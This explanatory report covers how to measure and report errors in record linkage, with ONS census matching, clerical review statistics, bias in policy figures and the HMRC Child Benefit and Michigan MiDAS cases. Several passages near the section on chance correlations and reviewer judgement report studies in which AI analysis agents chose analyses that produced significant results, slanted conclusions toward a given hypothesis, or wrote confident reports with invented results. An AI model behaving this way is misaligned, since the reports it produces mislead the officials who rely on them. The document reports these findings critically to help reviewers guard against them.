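| Yes | Above the upper threshold | 306,085 | None |
| Yes | In the review band | 221,430 | About 20,300 |
| Yes | Below the lower threshold | 3,109 | All |
| No | Above the upper threshold | 185 | All |

They then divided the links in the review band into two groups, or *strata*, by score. They set the sample sizes using *Neyman allocation*, which makes each stratum's sample proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of links in the stratum and *p* is the expected share of errors. About 205,000 links had high scores and an assumed error rate of 0.001%, while about 17,000 had low scores and an assumed rate of 0.1%. The formula gave samples of 11,090 high-scoring links and 9,192 low-scoring links.

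The low-scoring links were 8% of the band but 45% of the sample. On these assumptions, the checkers would find about nine false links. They would find fewer than two in a sample of the same size drawn in proportion to stratum size.

Even this sample gives only a rough estimate, with a standard error of more than a third of the error rate. Reducing the standard error to 30% of the error rate would have required over 35,000 checks in total, instead of about 23,500.

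For links that reviewers had made, the strata were the three review routes, and the plan was to check 1,866 links from pairs and clusters, 1,081 from households and 449 from candidate lists. Candidate lists were expected to supply under 3% of these links but were given 13% of the checks, because the ONS thought a tenth of the links from candidate lists might be false.

In the live operation, the ONS checked 20,000 automatic links and found one false link, then checked 2,000 of the reviewers' links and found 13. Its 95% confidence interval for overall precision runs from 99.913% to 99.981%, so even the lower end meets the target of 99.9%. But the checkers worked from the same records as the original reviewers, so they could have made the same mistakes, and the interval doesn't account for that.

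### How the ONS planned to find missed links

To find missed links, staff take survey records that are still unmatched and search the whole census for each one. This is the slowest kind of matching, so the ONS wanted the smallest sample needed to determine whether it had met the target.

A target of 0.25% allows one missed link for every 399 that the team finds. In 2011, there were 649,944 links, so the target allowed 1,629 missed links. About 60,000 survey records remained unmatched, and the target was met if fewer than 2.73% of them had a match in the census.

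Staff would first check 800 unmatched records for missed links. If they found more than 18, the team would improve the candidate lists or retrain reviewers, then test another 800. Otherwise, matching would continue, and the result would help set the size of the final sample.

The calculation is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a belief about the missed-link rate and updates it with each result. A *beta distribution* describes how likely each possible rate is. Beta(1, 1) treats all rates as equally likely. After staff find 18 missed links and 782 records with no match, it becomes Beta(19, 783). If they then find *z* missed links in a final sample of *N*, it becomes

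Beta(19 + *z*, 783 + *N* − *z*).

The ONS wanted 95% of this distribution to lie below 2.73%, and expected to need a final sample of about 2,000. If staff found missed links at the same rate as in the first 800, they would find 45 missed links in that sample, and the distribution would be Beta(64, 2738). About 94% of it lies below 2.73%, slightly short of the aim.

The required sample grows steeply if the first test goes a little worse. The last column below applies the same formula strictly, assuming that the rate stays the same in the final sample:

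| Missed links in the first 800 | Rate | Final sample in the ONS plan | Final sample for a full 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.25% | About 2,000 | About 2,400 |
| 19 | 2.38% | About 3,200 | About 5,000 |
| 20 | 2.50% | About 9,000 | About 13,000 |

The sample has to be large enough to distinguish the true rate from the limit. Because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the team needs about four times as many records if the gap between the rate and the limit halves. When the rate is almost at the limit, only a search of every unmatched record can show whether it is above or below, and the ONS planned to do that search in such a case.

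Repeating the test also makes the starting belief somewhat optimistic. If the true rate were 2.73%, a sample of 800 would have about a 24% chance of containing 18 or fewer missed links. With three attempts, the chance of passing at least once would be 56%, even if none of the changes between attempts had helped.

The 2021 data were far better. Only 12,221 survey records remained unmatched, which raised the limit to about 9.2% by the same calculation. The ONS searched for 800 of them and found 12 matches, a rate of 1.5%. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, about 2.6%, was well below the limit, so the larger sample was unnecessary.

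The separate comparison using NHS numbers supports this result. It found three missed links among 5,528, which puts the upper limit for the rate of missed links at about 0.16%, again within the target. However, it covered only people whose census and survey records had both been linked to the NHS, so it probably under-represents people with poor identifying details.

### What a clean sample can support

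If a smaller team finds no errors in a random sample of *n* links, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/*n*. For example, if 1% of links were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a sample of 300 with no errors supports a claim that the error rate is at most about 1%. To support a claim of 0.1%, the team needs a sample of about 3,000 links with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error.

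Where the sample comes from matters as much as its size. In the 2011 data, Shipsey and Edwards wanted to confirm that the 306,085 links both methods agreed on needed no checking. About 4,000 of these were missing from the reference set of 2011 matches. Staff checked 500 of the 4,000 and found no errors. By the simple rule, this allows for up to about 24 false links, if the reference set is right about the rest. Without a reference set, finding no errors in 500 links drawn from all 306,085 would have allowed for up to about 1,800.

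The rule also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker catches only 60% of wrong links, the limit becomes 5/*n*, so 300 links that all appear correct could have an error rate of 1.7%. Rejecting correct links makes the error rate look too high. If the checkers of the 2,000 reviewer-made links had wrongly rejected 1% of the correct ones, they would have reported about 20 correct links as false, more than the 13 false links the ONS found.

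### When nobody has the right answers

Often no identifier or expert can settle whether a link is correct. An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Design-based Estimation with Record-Linked Administrative Files* (Dasylva, 2014), assumed that reviews were free of error and called them a de facto gold standard. *Measuring the Quality of a Probabilistic Linkage through Clerical-Reviews* (Abeysundera, Akpoué et al., 2016) dropped that assumption. In its framework, several reviewers independently judge the same random sample of pairs, and latent class analysis estimates both the reviewers' error rates and the share of wrong links.

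Latent class analysis treats the truth as a hidden category and looks for the error rates that best explain the pattern of answers. In the invented band, suppose three people review all 10,000 links independently, and each catches 60% of wrong links and rejects 5% of right ones:

| Reviewers who reject the link | Wrong links | Right links | Total the team sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 6,859 | 6,987 |
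| One | 576 | 1,083 | 1,659 |
| Two | 864 | 57 | 921 |
| All three | 432 | 1 | 433 |

The team sees only the last column. Each reviewer rejects 16% of the links, so if every link were equally likely to be rejected, all three would reject the same link about 41 times. They do so 433 times, which indicates that some links are much more likely to be rejected than others. The method finds the rates that reproduce all four totals: 20% of links wrong, a 60% detection rate and a 5% false rejection rate. A majority vote would put the number of wrong links at 1,354 instead of 2,000.

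This calculation needs at least three reviewers, because two produce too few combinations of decisions to estimate all the rates. The team must also assume that reviewers reject wrong links more often than right ones. Otherwise, the totals would fit equally well with right and wrong swapped.

The method overestimates the detection rate when reviewers miss the same wrong links. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 wrong links look exactly like right ones, perhaps because they join twins whose first names are missing, and reviewers catch 80% of the other 1,500. Their true detection rate is 60%, but the team would estimate that there are 1,500 wrong links and that reviewers catch 80% of them. Reviewers who see the same AI proposal are likely to share more mistakes, so they should judge links without seeing it. The team needs outside evidence for links that no reviewer could judge correctly.

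Statisticians can also estimate linkage errors without reviewers, as Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024) do in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*. This avoids reviewers' mistakes, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on whether the model suits the data.

### Using a pilot sample

Neyman allocation requires an estimate of the error rate in each stratum, which a team may not have for a new dataset. The ONS could draw on its 2011 matches and its rehearsals for these estimates. *Pilot Samples for Estimation of Linkage Error* (Thomson and Wray, 2026) proposes checking about 30 links from each stratum first, then using the results to divide the rest of the sample among the strata. The paper's simulations suggest that larger pilots add little.

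With the same amount of review, this method gave a margin of error of 0.85%, compared with 0.93% when each stratum's sample was proportional to its size. A proportional sample would need about 20% more reviews to match the lower margin.

Pilot samples of 30 links work best where errors are fairly common. If 10% of the links in a stratum are wrong, a pilot has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If 0.1% are wrong, it has a 97% chance of finding none, and a team that then treated the error rate as zero would put no further checks there. Each stratum therefore needs a minimum sample, especially if it contains most of the links.

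The team must also set the boundaries between strata. Maizey, Platcha and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a generalisable stratification approach for clerical review of linked data*, describe ONS work on an algorithm that sets them from the distribution of match scores. They were still comparing it with fixed boundaries when they published their abstract.

### Error rates for different groups

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. The ONS estimated that it had missed 184 links out of about 448,000. If all 184 had been in a group with 2% of the links, that group's missed-link rate would have been about 2%, eight times the target. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the sample of 800 contained only 12 missed links, too few to compare missed-link rates across many groups.

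The ONS compared the people it had matched with those it had not. The share of adults aged 20 to 24 was more than three percentage points higher among the unmatched survey records than among the matched ones, and the share of people aged 45 to 84 was lower. Tomlin and Rutherford report the same broad patterns as in 2011, although most of the differences had shrunk.

These differences in match rates don't directly measure differences in error rates. A young adult's survey record may be unmatched because reviewers missed the link or because that person never filled in the census. The ONS attributes most of the difference to people who did not respond, which is reasonable because only about 1.5% of the unmatched records seem to have had a match. In a project with more missed links, the team would need to take a sample of unmatched records from each group and search for their matches.

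Estimating error rates separately for each group requires a much larger sample. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1% in each of ten groups, a team needs to check about 300 links per group, or 3,000 in all, and find no errors. For rare problems, it can use *inverse sampling*, in which staff keep checking records until they have found a set number of cases. The ONS used this method to estimate how often people in particular groups appeared twice in the census, aiming for a standard error below 10% of each estimate, which takes roughly 100 duplicates per group.

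Detection rates may also vary between groups. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong links for most people but 50% for a tenth of the population, the overall rate is still 77%. Known-answer links should therefore include enough cases from groups whose names or addresses reviewers are likely to misread.

### Signs in the review log

A supervisor can use the review log to decide whose work to check. Warning signs include decisions made faster than anyone could read the records, long runs of acceptances, and difficult pairs that a reviewer accepted without opening the extra details. None of these proves a mistake, because some pairs are obvious and long runs of acceptances are normal when most proposals are right.

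A normal decision time is not reassuring either, since Beck and colleagues found little link between time and accuracy in their raw correlations. In the New York part of Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people who saw GPT-4's themes already highlighted spent an average of 66 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 for people who worked unaided. The aided group had an extra question to answer, which may explain the difference, but they still followed the suggestions despite the added time.

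Supervisors can test whether fast decisions are wrong more often in their own team by re-checking accepted links from the fastest decisions and from ordinary ones. The checkers should not know which group a link came from. If 10% of the ordinary acceptances and 20% of the fast ones are wrong, samples of 200 from each group have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fast reviewer whose links are as accurate as everyone else's has no reason to slow down.

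## Checking correlations and carrying link errors into policy figures

Once a team knows how many links are wrong, it still has to work out how much those errors change the figure a policymaker will use. Suppose a department links a survey of 10,000 pupils to their exam results. The true pass rate is 73% for pupils with a library card and 58% for those without, a gap of 15 percentage points. The overall pass rate is 62%.

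### What wrong links do to a correlation

A wrong link gives a pupil someone else's exam result. If the other pupil is effectively random, that result has a 62% chance of being a pass, whether or not the first pupil has a library card. With 10% of links wrong, the measured pass rate falls to about 72% for cardholders and rises to about 58.5% for the others, which shrinks the gap to 13.5 points.

The gap is a *regression slope*, the average change in one variable for each one-unit increase in another. If a share *e* of links is wrong at random, the measured slope is (1 − *e*) times the true one. The correlation shrinks by the same factor, because random link errors don't change the spread of either variable.

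In the invented review band, 0.79% of the links the strict team accepted were wrong. That error rate would reduce the gap from 15 points to 14.9, which hardly matters. But if one group has 5% of the links and a tenth of its links are wrong, it accounts for 0.5 of the 0.79 percentage points. Its measured gap would be 13.5 points, while everyone else's would stay close to 15. An official might mistake the effect of that group's less accurate links for evidence that library cards matter less for the group.

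The formula assumes that wrong links are equally likely for every kind of person and that the wrong partner's result is unrelated to the first person's data. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, give a more general version:

measured slope = (1 − *e*) × slope among right links + *e* × slope among wrong links.

The last term is often not zero. Software tends to confuse people of the same age and sex who live in the same area, and such people often have similar incomes or exam results. If 10% of links are wrong and the slope among them is half the true slope, the estimated effect shrinks by only 5%.

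False links can also create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have died, and the software wrongly links 1% of the survivors to a death register. The data will show 199 deaths, nearly twice the true number. If another group has the same death rate but no false links, the first group will appear much less healthy.

### Why missed links can push a result either way

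If links are missing at random, the analyst has fewer records and a less precise estimate, but no bias. Bias arises when the chance of a missed link depends on what the analyst is studying. Kvalsvig, Gibb and Teng (2019), in *Linkage error and linkage bias*, show this with a hypothetical comparison of diabetes among people from "Island A" and a reference population. In the linked data, people from the island are 1.8 times as likely to have diabetes. The software misses 2% of links in the reference population, and the true ratio depends on which islanders it misses. The last row below swaps the percentages in the second:

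| Islanders with diabetes missed | Islanders without diabetes missed | Measured ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.80 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.80 | 2.13 |

The first row has by far the most missed links but no bias. In the second row, people without diabetes drop out more often, so diabetes looks too common among those who remain. The opposite happens in the third. An analyst who sees only the linked data can't tell which row applies.

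When an analyst treats the absence of a link as information, a missed link puts a wrong value in the data. Doidge and colleagues describe a study that linked prisoners to a register of deaths, where a prisoner without a link would count as alive. The researchers tested the linkage on 311 prisoners known to have died in prison, and it missed 36 of them, or 12%. If it missed other deaths at the same rate and made no false links, the true number of deaths was about 13% higher than the linked data showed. A death rate twice that of the general population would have appeared only 1.8 times as high.

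Missed links lowered the death count in that study, but they would have raised the ONS's population estimate by about 5% if the ONS had relied on automatic links alone. The bias can also differ by group. In a Swiss study that Doidge and colleagues cite, missed links made the estimated death rates too low, especially at older ages.

### Chance correlations among many indicators

Tools that propose correlations between indicators can produce false findings even when every record is correct. Fifty indicators form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If none of the indicators are related, about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 61, will still pass the usual 5% significance test. A tool that displays only the significant pairs would show a policymaker about 61 findings, all due to chance.

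The *p-value* of a correlation is the chance of finding one at least as strong if the two indicators were unrelated. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for many tests, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 1,225 pairs, a correlation must have a p-value below about 0.00004 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it rejects many real relationships.

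A less strict approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. In the usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. For a 5% false discovery rate among 1,225 pairs, the limit is 0.00004 for the smallest p-value, 0.0004 for the tenth and 0.004 for the hundredth. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that pair and every pair with a smaller one.

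*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) uses the example of an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real. If each real one has an 80% chance of passing the ordinary 5% test, the approximate results are:

| Rule | Real correlations accepted | Chance correlations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% limit for each test | 8 | 4.5 |
| Bonferroni | 2.5 | 0.05 |
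| 5% false discovery rate | 4 | 0.2 |

Controlling the false discovery rate suits a tool that produces a list for people to investigate, because one bad suggestion among 20 does little harm. The Bonferroni correction is safer if a department will act on a finding without further checks.

Neither correction solves the problem of steadily drifting series, which probably affected the Indian study of development indicators. The standard calculation treats each year as separate evidence, so it gives the correlation between two such series a tiny p-value. Analysts can reduce this problem by correlating year-to-year changes instead of levels.

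The corrections also depend on knowing how many tests the tool ran. An AI agent that writes and runs its own analysis may try several versions and report one. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) measured this by running agents repeatedly on the same data. On a question about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search but still chose a given analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. If there were no real effect, selection that strong would make about 11% of its reported results significant instead of 5%. On other data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. The paper proposes using an agent's measured selectivity to correct its p-values, but a team would have to measure that selectivity again for each new model and task.

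### Testing on data the tool has not seen

The team can test correlations on new data without knowing how many patterns the tool tried. *VizRec* (2018), which describes a system that recommends charts, calls such a test the simplest and safest remedy. The team sets aside part of the data before the search starts, then tests each proposed correlation on that part. Of the 61 chance correlations, about three would pass a second 5% test, and only one or two of those would point in the same direction as before.

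Setting data aside leaves less for the search, so the tool may miss weak relationships. It also works only if the new data are independent. Splitting a national series into earlier and later years does not help much if both periods share the same drift. Data from other regions or countries are usually better, unless they share it too.

A team using a language model also has to consider what was in its training data. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some AI analysts reproduced published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset, and others wrote confident reports with invented results. The researchers therefore had another model check each run's full transcript against the reported numbers. A government team should choose new data that is unpublished or more recent than the model's training data, and have someone rerun the code.

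### Four questions for the reviewer

A reviewer who receives a proposed correlation can work through these questions in order:

1. **Is the link between the datasets sound?** For linked records, the reviewer needs the estimated rates of wrong and missed links, including those for the groups in the comparison. For published indicators, the reviewer checks that both cover the same places and periods and that their definitions have not changed.
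2. **Does the pattern recur in new data?** The reviewer looks for a similar size and the same direction, as well as a significant result.
3. **What third factor could produce it?** The reviewer lists plausible causes of both variables and compares people or places that are alike in those respects.
4. **Would the policy act on a cause?** The reviewer asks what would happen to the second variable if the government changed the first.

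The order matters because a misleading pattern can recur in new data. The new data can contain the same errors if the team links it in the same way, and a third factor can produce the same correlation every year.

In the library example, suppose parents' education explains the whole gap:

| Parents | Pupils with a card | Pupils without a card | Pass rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 2,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
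| Non-graduates | 600 | 5,400 | 50% |

Within each row, pupils with and without a card do equally well. Cardholders do better overall only because most of them have graduate parents. The 15-point gap would probably recur next year, but giving every pupil a card would not raise the pass rate.

Real data are rarely this clear. If a gap of five points remained among pupils with similar parents, the cardholders might still be keener readers, or good results might have encouraged them to join the library. A trial that gives cards to pupils at randomly chosen schools would test the policy itself.

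Reviewers should not rely on the tool's own wording for the fourth question. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave three language models health scenarios that contained too little information to establish a cause, and all three systematically inferred one anyway. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer can still ask which trial or comparison supports the causal claim.

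### How well people judge suggested patterns

Experiments on people who review patterns or AI analyses suggest that the four questions need to be explicit. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) asked marketing and sales professionals to evaluate AI analyses of marketing data. Participants received plain-language explanations, repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes, and instructions to look for those mistakes. They still frequently missed critical flaws, including many that required no technical knowledge to recognise.

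People also find false patterns without AI. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes an experiment in which 28 moderately experienced analysts explored samples with an interactive charting tool. The researchers had generated the samples from a known population, so they could check each conclusion. They estimated that over 60% of the conclusions were spurious. The rate in ordinary work may differ, since analysts also use charts to check data quality or get ideas, and don't treat everything they notice as a finding.

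Reviewers' existing beliefs affect what they see. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) showed people scatterplots in which a trend and separate clusters were about equally visible. The researchers labelled the axes either with variables most people think are causally related, such as study time and grades, or with variables most people think are not, such as travel time to school and grades. Sixty people took part online, and another 10 explained their thinking in person.

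When the labels suggested a cause, people more often noticed the trend and thought the relationship was causal. When a pattern conflicted with their beliefs, they tended to explain it away with hidden factors or missing data. Wang and colleagues analysed what people said rather than how often they were wrong, so the experiment can't show how many false patterns people would accept because of such beliefs.

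This is a particular risk for the third question. Reviewers may look hard for a third factor when a correlation surprises them and skip the search when it fits their expectations. They should list possible third factors for every correlation. Recording what they expect before they see the chart may also help, since *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) reports fewer false discoveries with a similar procedure.

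Reviewers also need access to the source data. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists who used an AI agent on their own tissue data. All ten went back to images to assess its work, and eight had trouble following what the agent was doing. Four opened a separate image viewer because the agent's static charts were not enough. The study did not measure how many mistakes the biologists missed, but it suggests that even experts can't judge an analysis from its final chart alone.

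An AI agent's written conclusion can be less reliable than the numbers behind it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers ran one agent 20 times with neutral instructions and 20 times with instructions to choose the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. The agent's conclusions supported the hypothesis in 2 of the neutral runs and 18 of the instructed runs, although its estimates barely changed. A reviewer should read the estimate and the rule for interpreting it before reading the agent's summary.

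A second AI opinion may not settle the matter. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that AI analysts reached different results from the same data, much as human analysts do, and that AI peer review did not remove the differences. Where results converged, the AI analysts seemed to be imitating example papers rather than judging which method was better.

### What should accompany the figure

Link errors often go unreported. Kvalsvig and colleagues looked at 397 projects that used New Zealand's Integrated Data Infrastructure, a large collection of linked government data, and found that only two mentioned linkage bias. Ordinary confidence intervals, like those from the Department for Transport's consultation tool, also leave out link errors.

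The policymaker first needs an estimate of the link error and needs to know how the team obtained it, because different methods can give very different estimates. Robach and colleagues linked two waves of an Italian household survey using birth year, sex, marital status, region of birth and occupation. At their chosen threshold, 16% of links were wrong. The estimate based on the software's own match probabilities was 2%, and the estimate based on adding synthetic records that should not match anyone was 10%. They knew the true figure only because the survey had identifiers that they had withheld from the software.

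If wrong links are random, the team can correct the result by dividing it by (1 − *e*). Suppose reviewers check 400 randomly chosen links in the library study and find 40 wrong. The error rate is then probably between 7% and 13%, so the corrected gap is between 14.5 and 15.5 points, before accounting for ordinary sampling uncertainty. When errors are not random, the team needs a more complex method. *Design-Based Estimation with Record-Linked Administrative Files and a Clerical Review Sample* combines the linked files with reviewers' decisions on a random sample of pairs. This requires reliable reviewers.

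The policymaker also needs results for stricter and looser thresholds. Analysts can calculate these only if the linkage team gives them the uncertain links and match scores, as Doidge and colleagues recommend. Similar results across thresholds are reassuring, but the true value may still lie outside their range. For example, if 3%, 10% and 18% of links are wrong at the strict, middle and loose thresholds, the measured library gap is 14.6, 13.5 and 12.3 points, all below the true 15.

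The same can happen with real data. Researchers in rural Tanzania compared automated links with a more reliable set and found that up to 40% of the automated links were false at the loosest threshold. *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses* reports bias at every threshold they tried. In the Italian survey, Robach and colleagues found that false links distorted the result at a loose threshold, while at a very strict one the people still linked were too unusual to represent the rest. A threshold in between gave a more accurate result but kept only 26% of the true links.

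Finally, the note should state what people reviewed and what they did not. For the library figure, it might contain:

| Item | What the policymaker reads |
|---|---|
| Result | Cardholders passed more often by 13.5 percentage points, or about 15 after correction for wrong links |
| Link error | About 10% of links are wrong (probably 7% to 13%), based on a random check of 400 |
| Other thresholds | The uncorrected gap ranges from 12.3 to 14.6 points |
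| Reviewed | All pairs in the review band, once each, and the 400 sampled links |
| Not reviewed | Pairs below the lower threshold, so the number of missed links is unknown |
| Cause | No gap remains between pupils whose parents have similar education, so the data do not support giving out cards to raise results |

If space is short, the last row should take priority, because comparing similar pupils removes the gap, while correcting the links changes it by 1.5 points.

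## Verifying a link before acting against a person

An analyst could correct the library figure without knowing which links were wrong. But before stopping someone's payment, an official needs to know whether that person's link is right, and high average accuracy across the links can't establish that.

In 2024, as part of a pilot, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen people who received Child Benefit, a regular payment to people raising children. The Home Office compared them with airline data and identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC investigated 4,183 of these and found that 1,938 were eligible or had a job in the UK. These 1,938 people were under 1% of the sample but 46% of those investigated.

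Before acting on a link, a department needs evidence about the person that doesn't come from the link. It also needs to let the person respond before they lose money.

### Travel records and Child Benefit

The fullest account of what HMRC did next is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. Some people move abroad and keep receiving the money.

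HMRC could use travel data to look for people who had moved abroad, but the Home Office warned it that the data alone could not establish residency. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The match also used only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry still appeared to be abroad.

In both cases the link was right, because the booking did belong to the claimant. The mistake was to infer from the booking that the claimant lived abroad. A clerical reviewer who compared names and birth dates would have approved the link. The data also contained some false links, in which the travel record belonged to someone else.

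In the pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. They used Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct income tax. This check cleared 527 people before HMRC contacted them. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 people as soon as it opened an enquiry, and found 61% of them ineligible.

The process changed when HMRC expanded it, and again after the expansion went wrong:

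| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August to October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights, past 12 months | Flights, past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| PAYE check | Before contact | After suspension | Before contact |
| Suspension of payments | At the start | At the start | Only if the claimant doesn't reply within a month |

HMRC had planned to run the first rollout with staff experienced in similar enquiries, but they were not available in time. It judged the PAYE check too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. In Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), a minister instead said that HMRC removed the check to streamline the process. Staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025 without a formal risk assessment, and no single senior official was responsible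 for the exercise. HMRC had not planned the extension to five years and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes some of the families affected. One had missed a flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others had booked business trips but changed their plans. For most European destinations, people flagged from their travel records received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. They had a month to reply, and their payments were suspended in the meantime. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children would lose about £45 a week.

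HMRC realised something was wrong around mid-October, when calls from claimants rose. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, before it stopped at the end of the month. Its performance measures covered fraud found and losses prevented, but included no targets for how it treated claimants.

### What the figure of 17,048 counted

In January 2026, HMRC told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants (72%) by the end of December, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). The 17,048 figure was widely reported as the number of parents wrongly affected. HMRC later found recording errors. It had included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit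 compliance exercise* (2026).

In a letter of 2 September, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the latest figures. By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants (61%) as eligible and 9,300 (39%) as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. The corrected figure for eligible claimants in December is 12,800, about 4,200 below the number of resumed payments reported in January.

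Both totals are uncertain. From late October, HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have cleared some people who were not eligible. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible families. In the pilot, claimants later overturned around 14% of the decisions against them, according to The Detail.

The rate was much worse than the overall rate in Northern Ireland, where many people fly home through Dublin and cross the land border. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found that 744 of them (90%) were eligible.

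The missing PAYE check explains only part of the harm. A simplified version of the check cleared 5,327 people when HMRC brought it back. Another 8,829 had proved their eligibility in other ways by April 2026, and many of them would have lost payments even if HMRC had kept the check, because PAYE doesn't cover self-employed people or parents without a job. A month's notice before suspension would have protected anyone who could answer in time, whatever their employment.

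HMRC now gives that notice. It also excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland and children born after the supposed absence, and it asks for two pieces of evidence instead of four. By 27 July 2026 it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and it found the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed ones.

Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout, but the PAYE check now removes people before an enquiry opens. Without the 5,327 PAYE cases, about half the people in the first rollout were ineligible too. So the early results don't show that HMRC's other changes have made the match more accurate. They may understate the match's accuracy, however, because HMRC took longer to confirm ineligible cases in the first rollout. An eligible family who replies on time now keeps its money while HMRC checks, which is a clearer improvement.

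### What the staff could check

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, and that staff decided each suspension using guidance and the claimant's circumstances. Its example was a claimant who asks for more time, but nobody could have asked before the suspension, because the first letter told claimants that their payments had already stopped. Before suspending payments, staff had the travel match and a few basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died or worked abroad for the government. Even a conscientious person with only that information would have suspended most of the eligible families.

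This was data matching, and nobody has shown that AI had a role in it. The Home Office applied a fixed test, an apparent absence of at least 12 weeks. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in an online incident monitor, calls it an AI system because it automatically tracked and flagged people, but simple rules can do that too. The entry's summary is machine-written, and the OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

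### Unemployment fraud findings in Michigan

The US state of Michigan removed the human check from many of its unemployment fraud decisions. In October 2013, its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared benefit claims with other records, including the wages employers reported. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. The agency could then demand repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages or tax refunds.

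As in the British case, a correct record link could lead to a wrong conclusion. Claimants who sued the state alleged that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly wages evenly across all the weeks in the quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would seem to have earned money while claiming. The agency also sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used, so a failure to reply was poor evidence of guilt.

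Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of the state's later review:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff took part in nearly 10,000 wrong findings of fraud, so involving a person was not enough to prevent such errors. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, but this doesn't prove that they prevented mistakes, because they may have handled different cases, such as those in which the claimant had replied.

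### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now testing a machine-learning model earlier in the process. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reports that the model helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, go to a Targeted Case Review. These reviews check whether claimants are getting the right amount, and the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claimant may be found to be receiving too much or too little.

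This is a recent change. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records a minister's statement in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these reviews. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records another minister's answer on 22 October 2026 that the department did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That answer is compatible with the test, because a Targeted Case Review checks accuracy and is not necessarily a fraud investigation. The MP had asked how many claims models had referred each year, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups, but the answer included none of these figures.

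The DWP says that a member of staff will always make the decision on a case selected in the test. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, says that existing safeguards and equality standards apply, and that the department will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A model that learns from past cases could repeat the pattern. The group also says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so about four in five people go through a review that finds none.

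The 21% rate could also be a reason to use a better model. At that rate, the department must review 1,000 claims to find 210 errors, and the other 790 claims are correct. If a model raised the rate to 40%, the department could find the same 210 errors in 525 reviews and would disturb only 315 people with correct claims. No published evidence shows that the model on trial can reach that rate.

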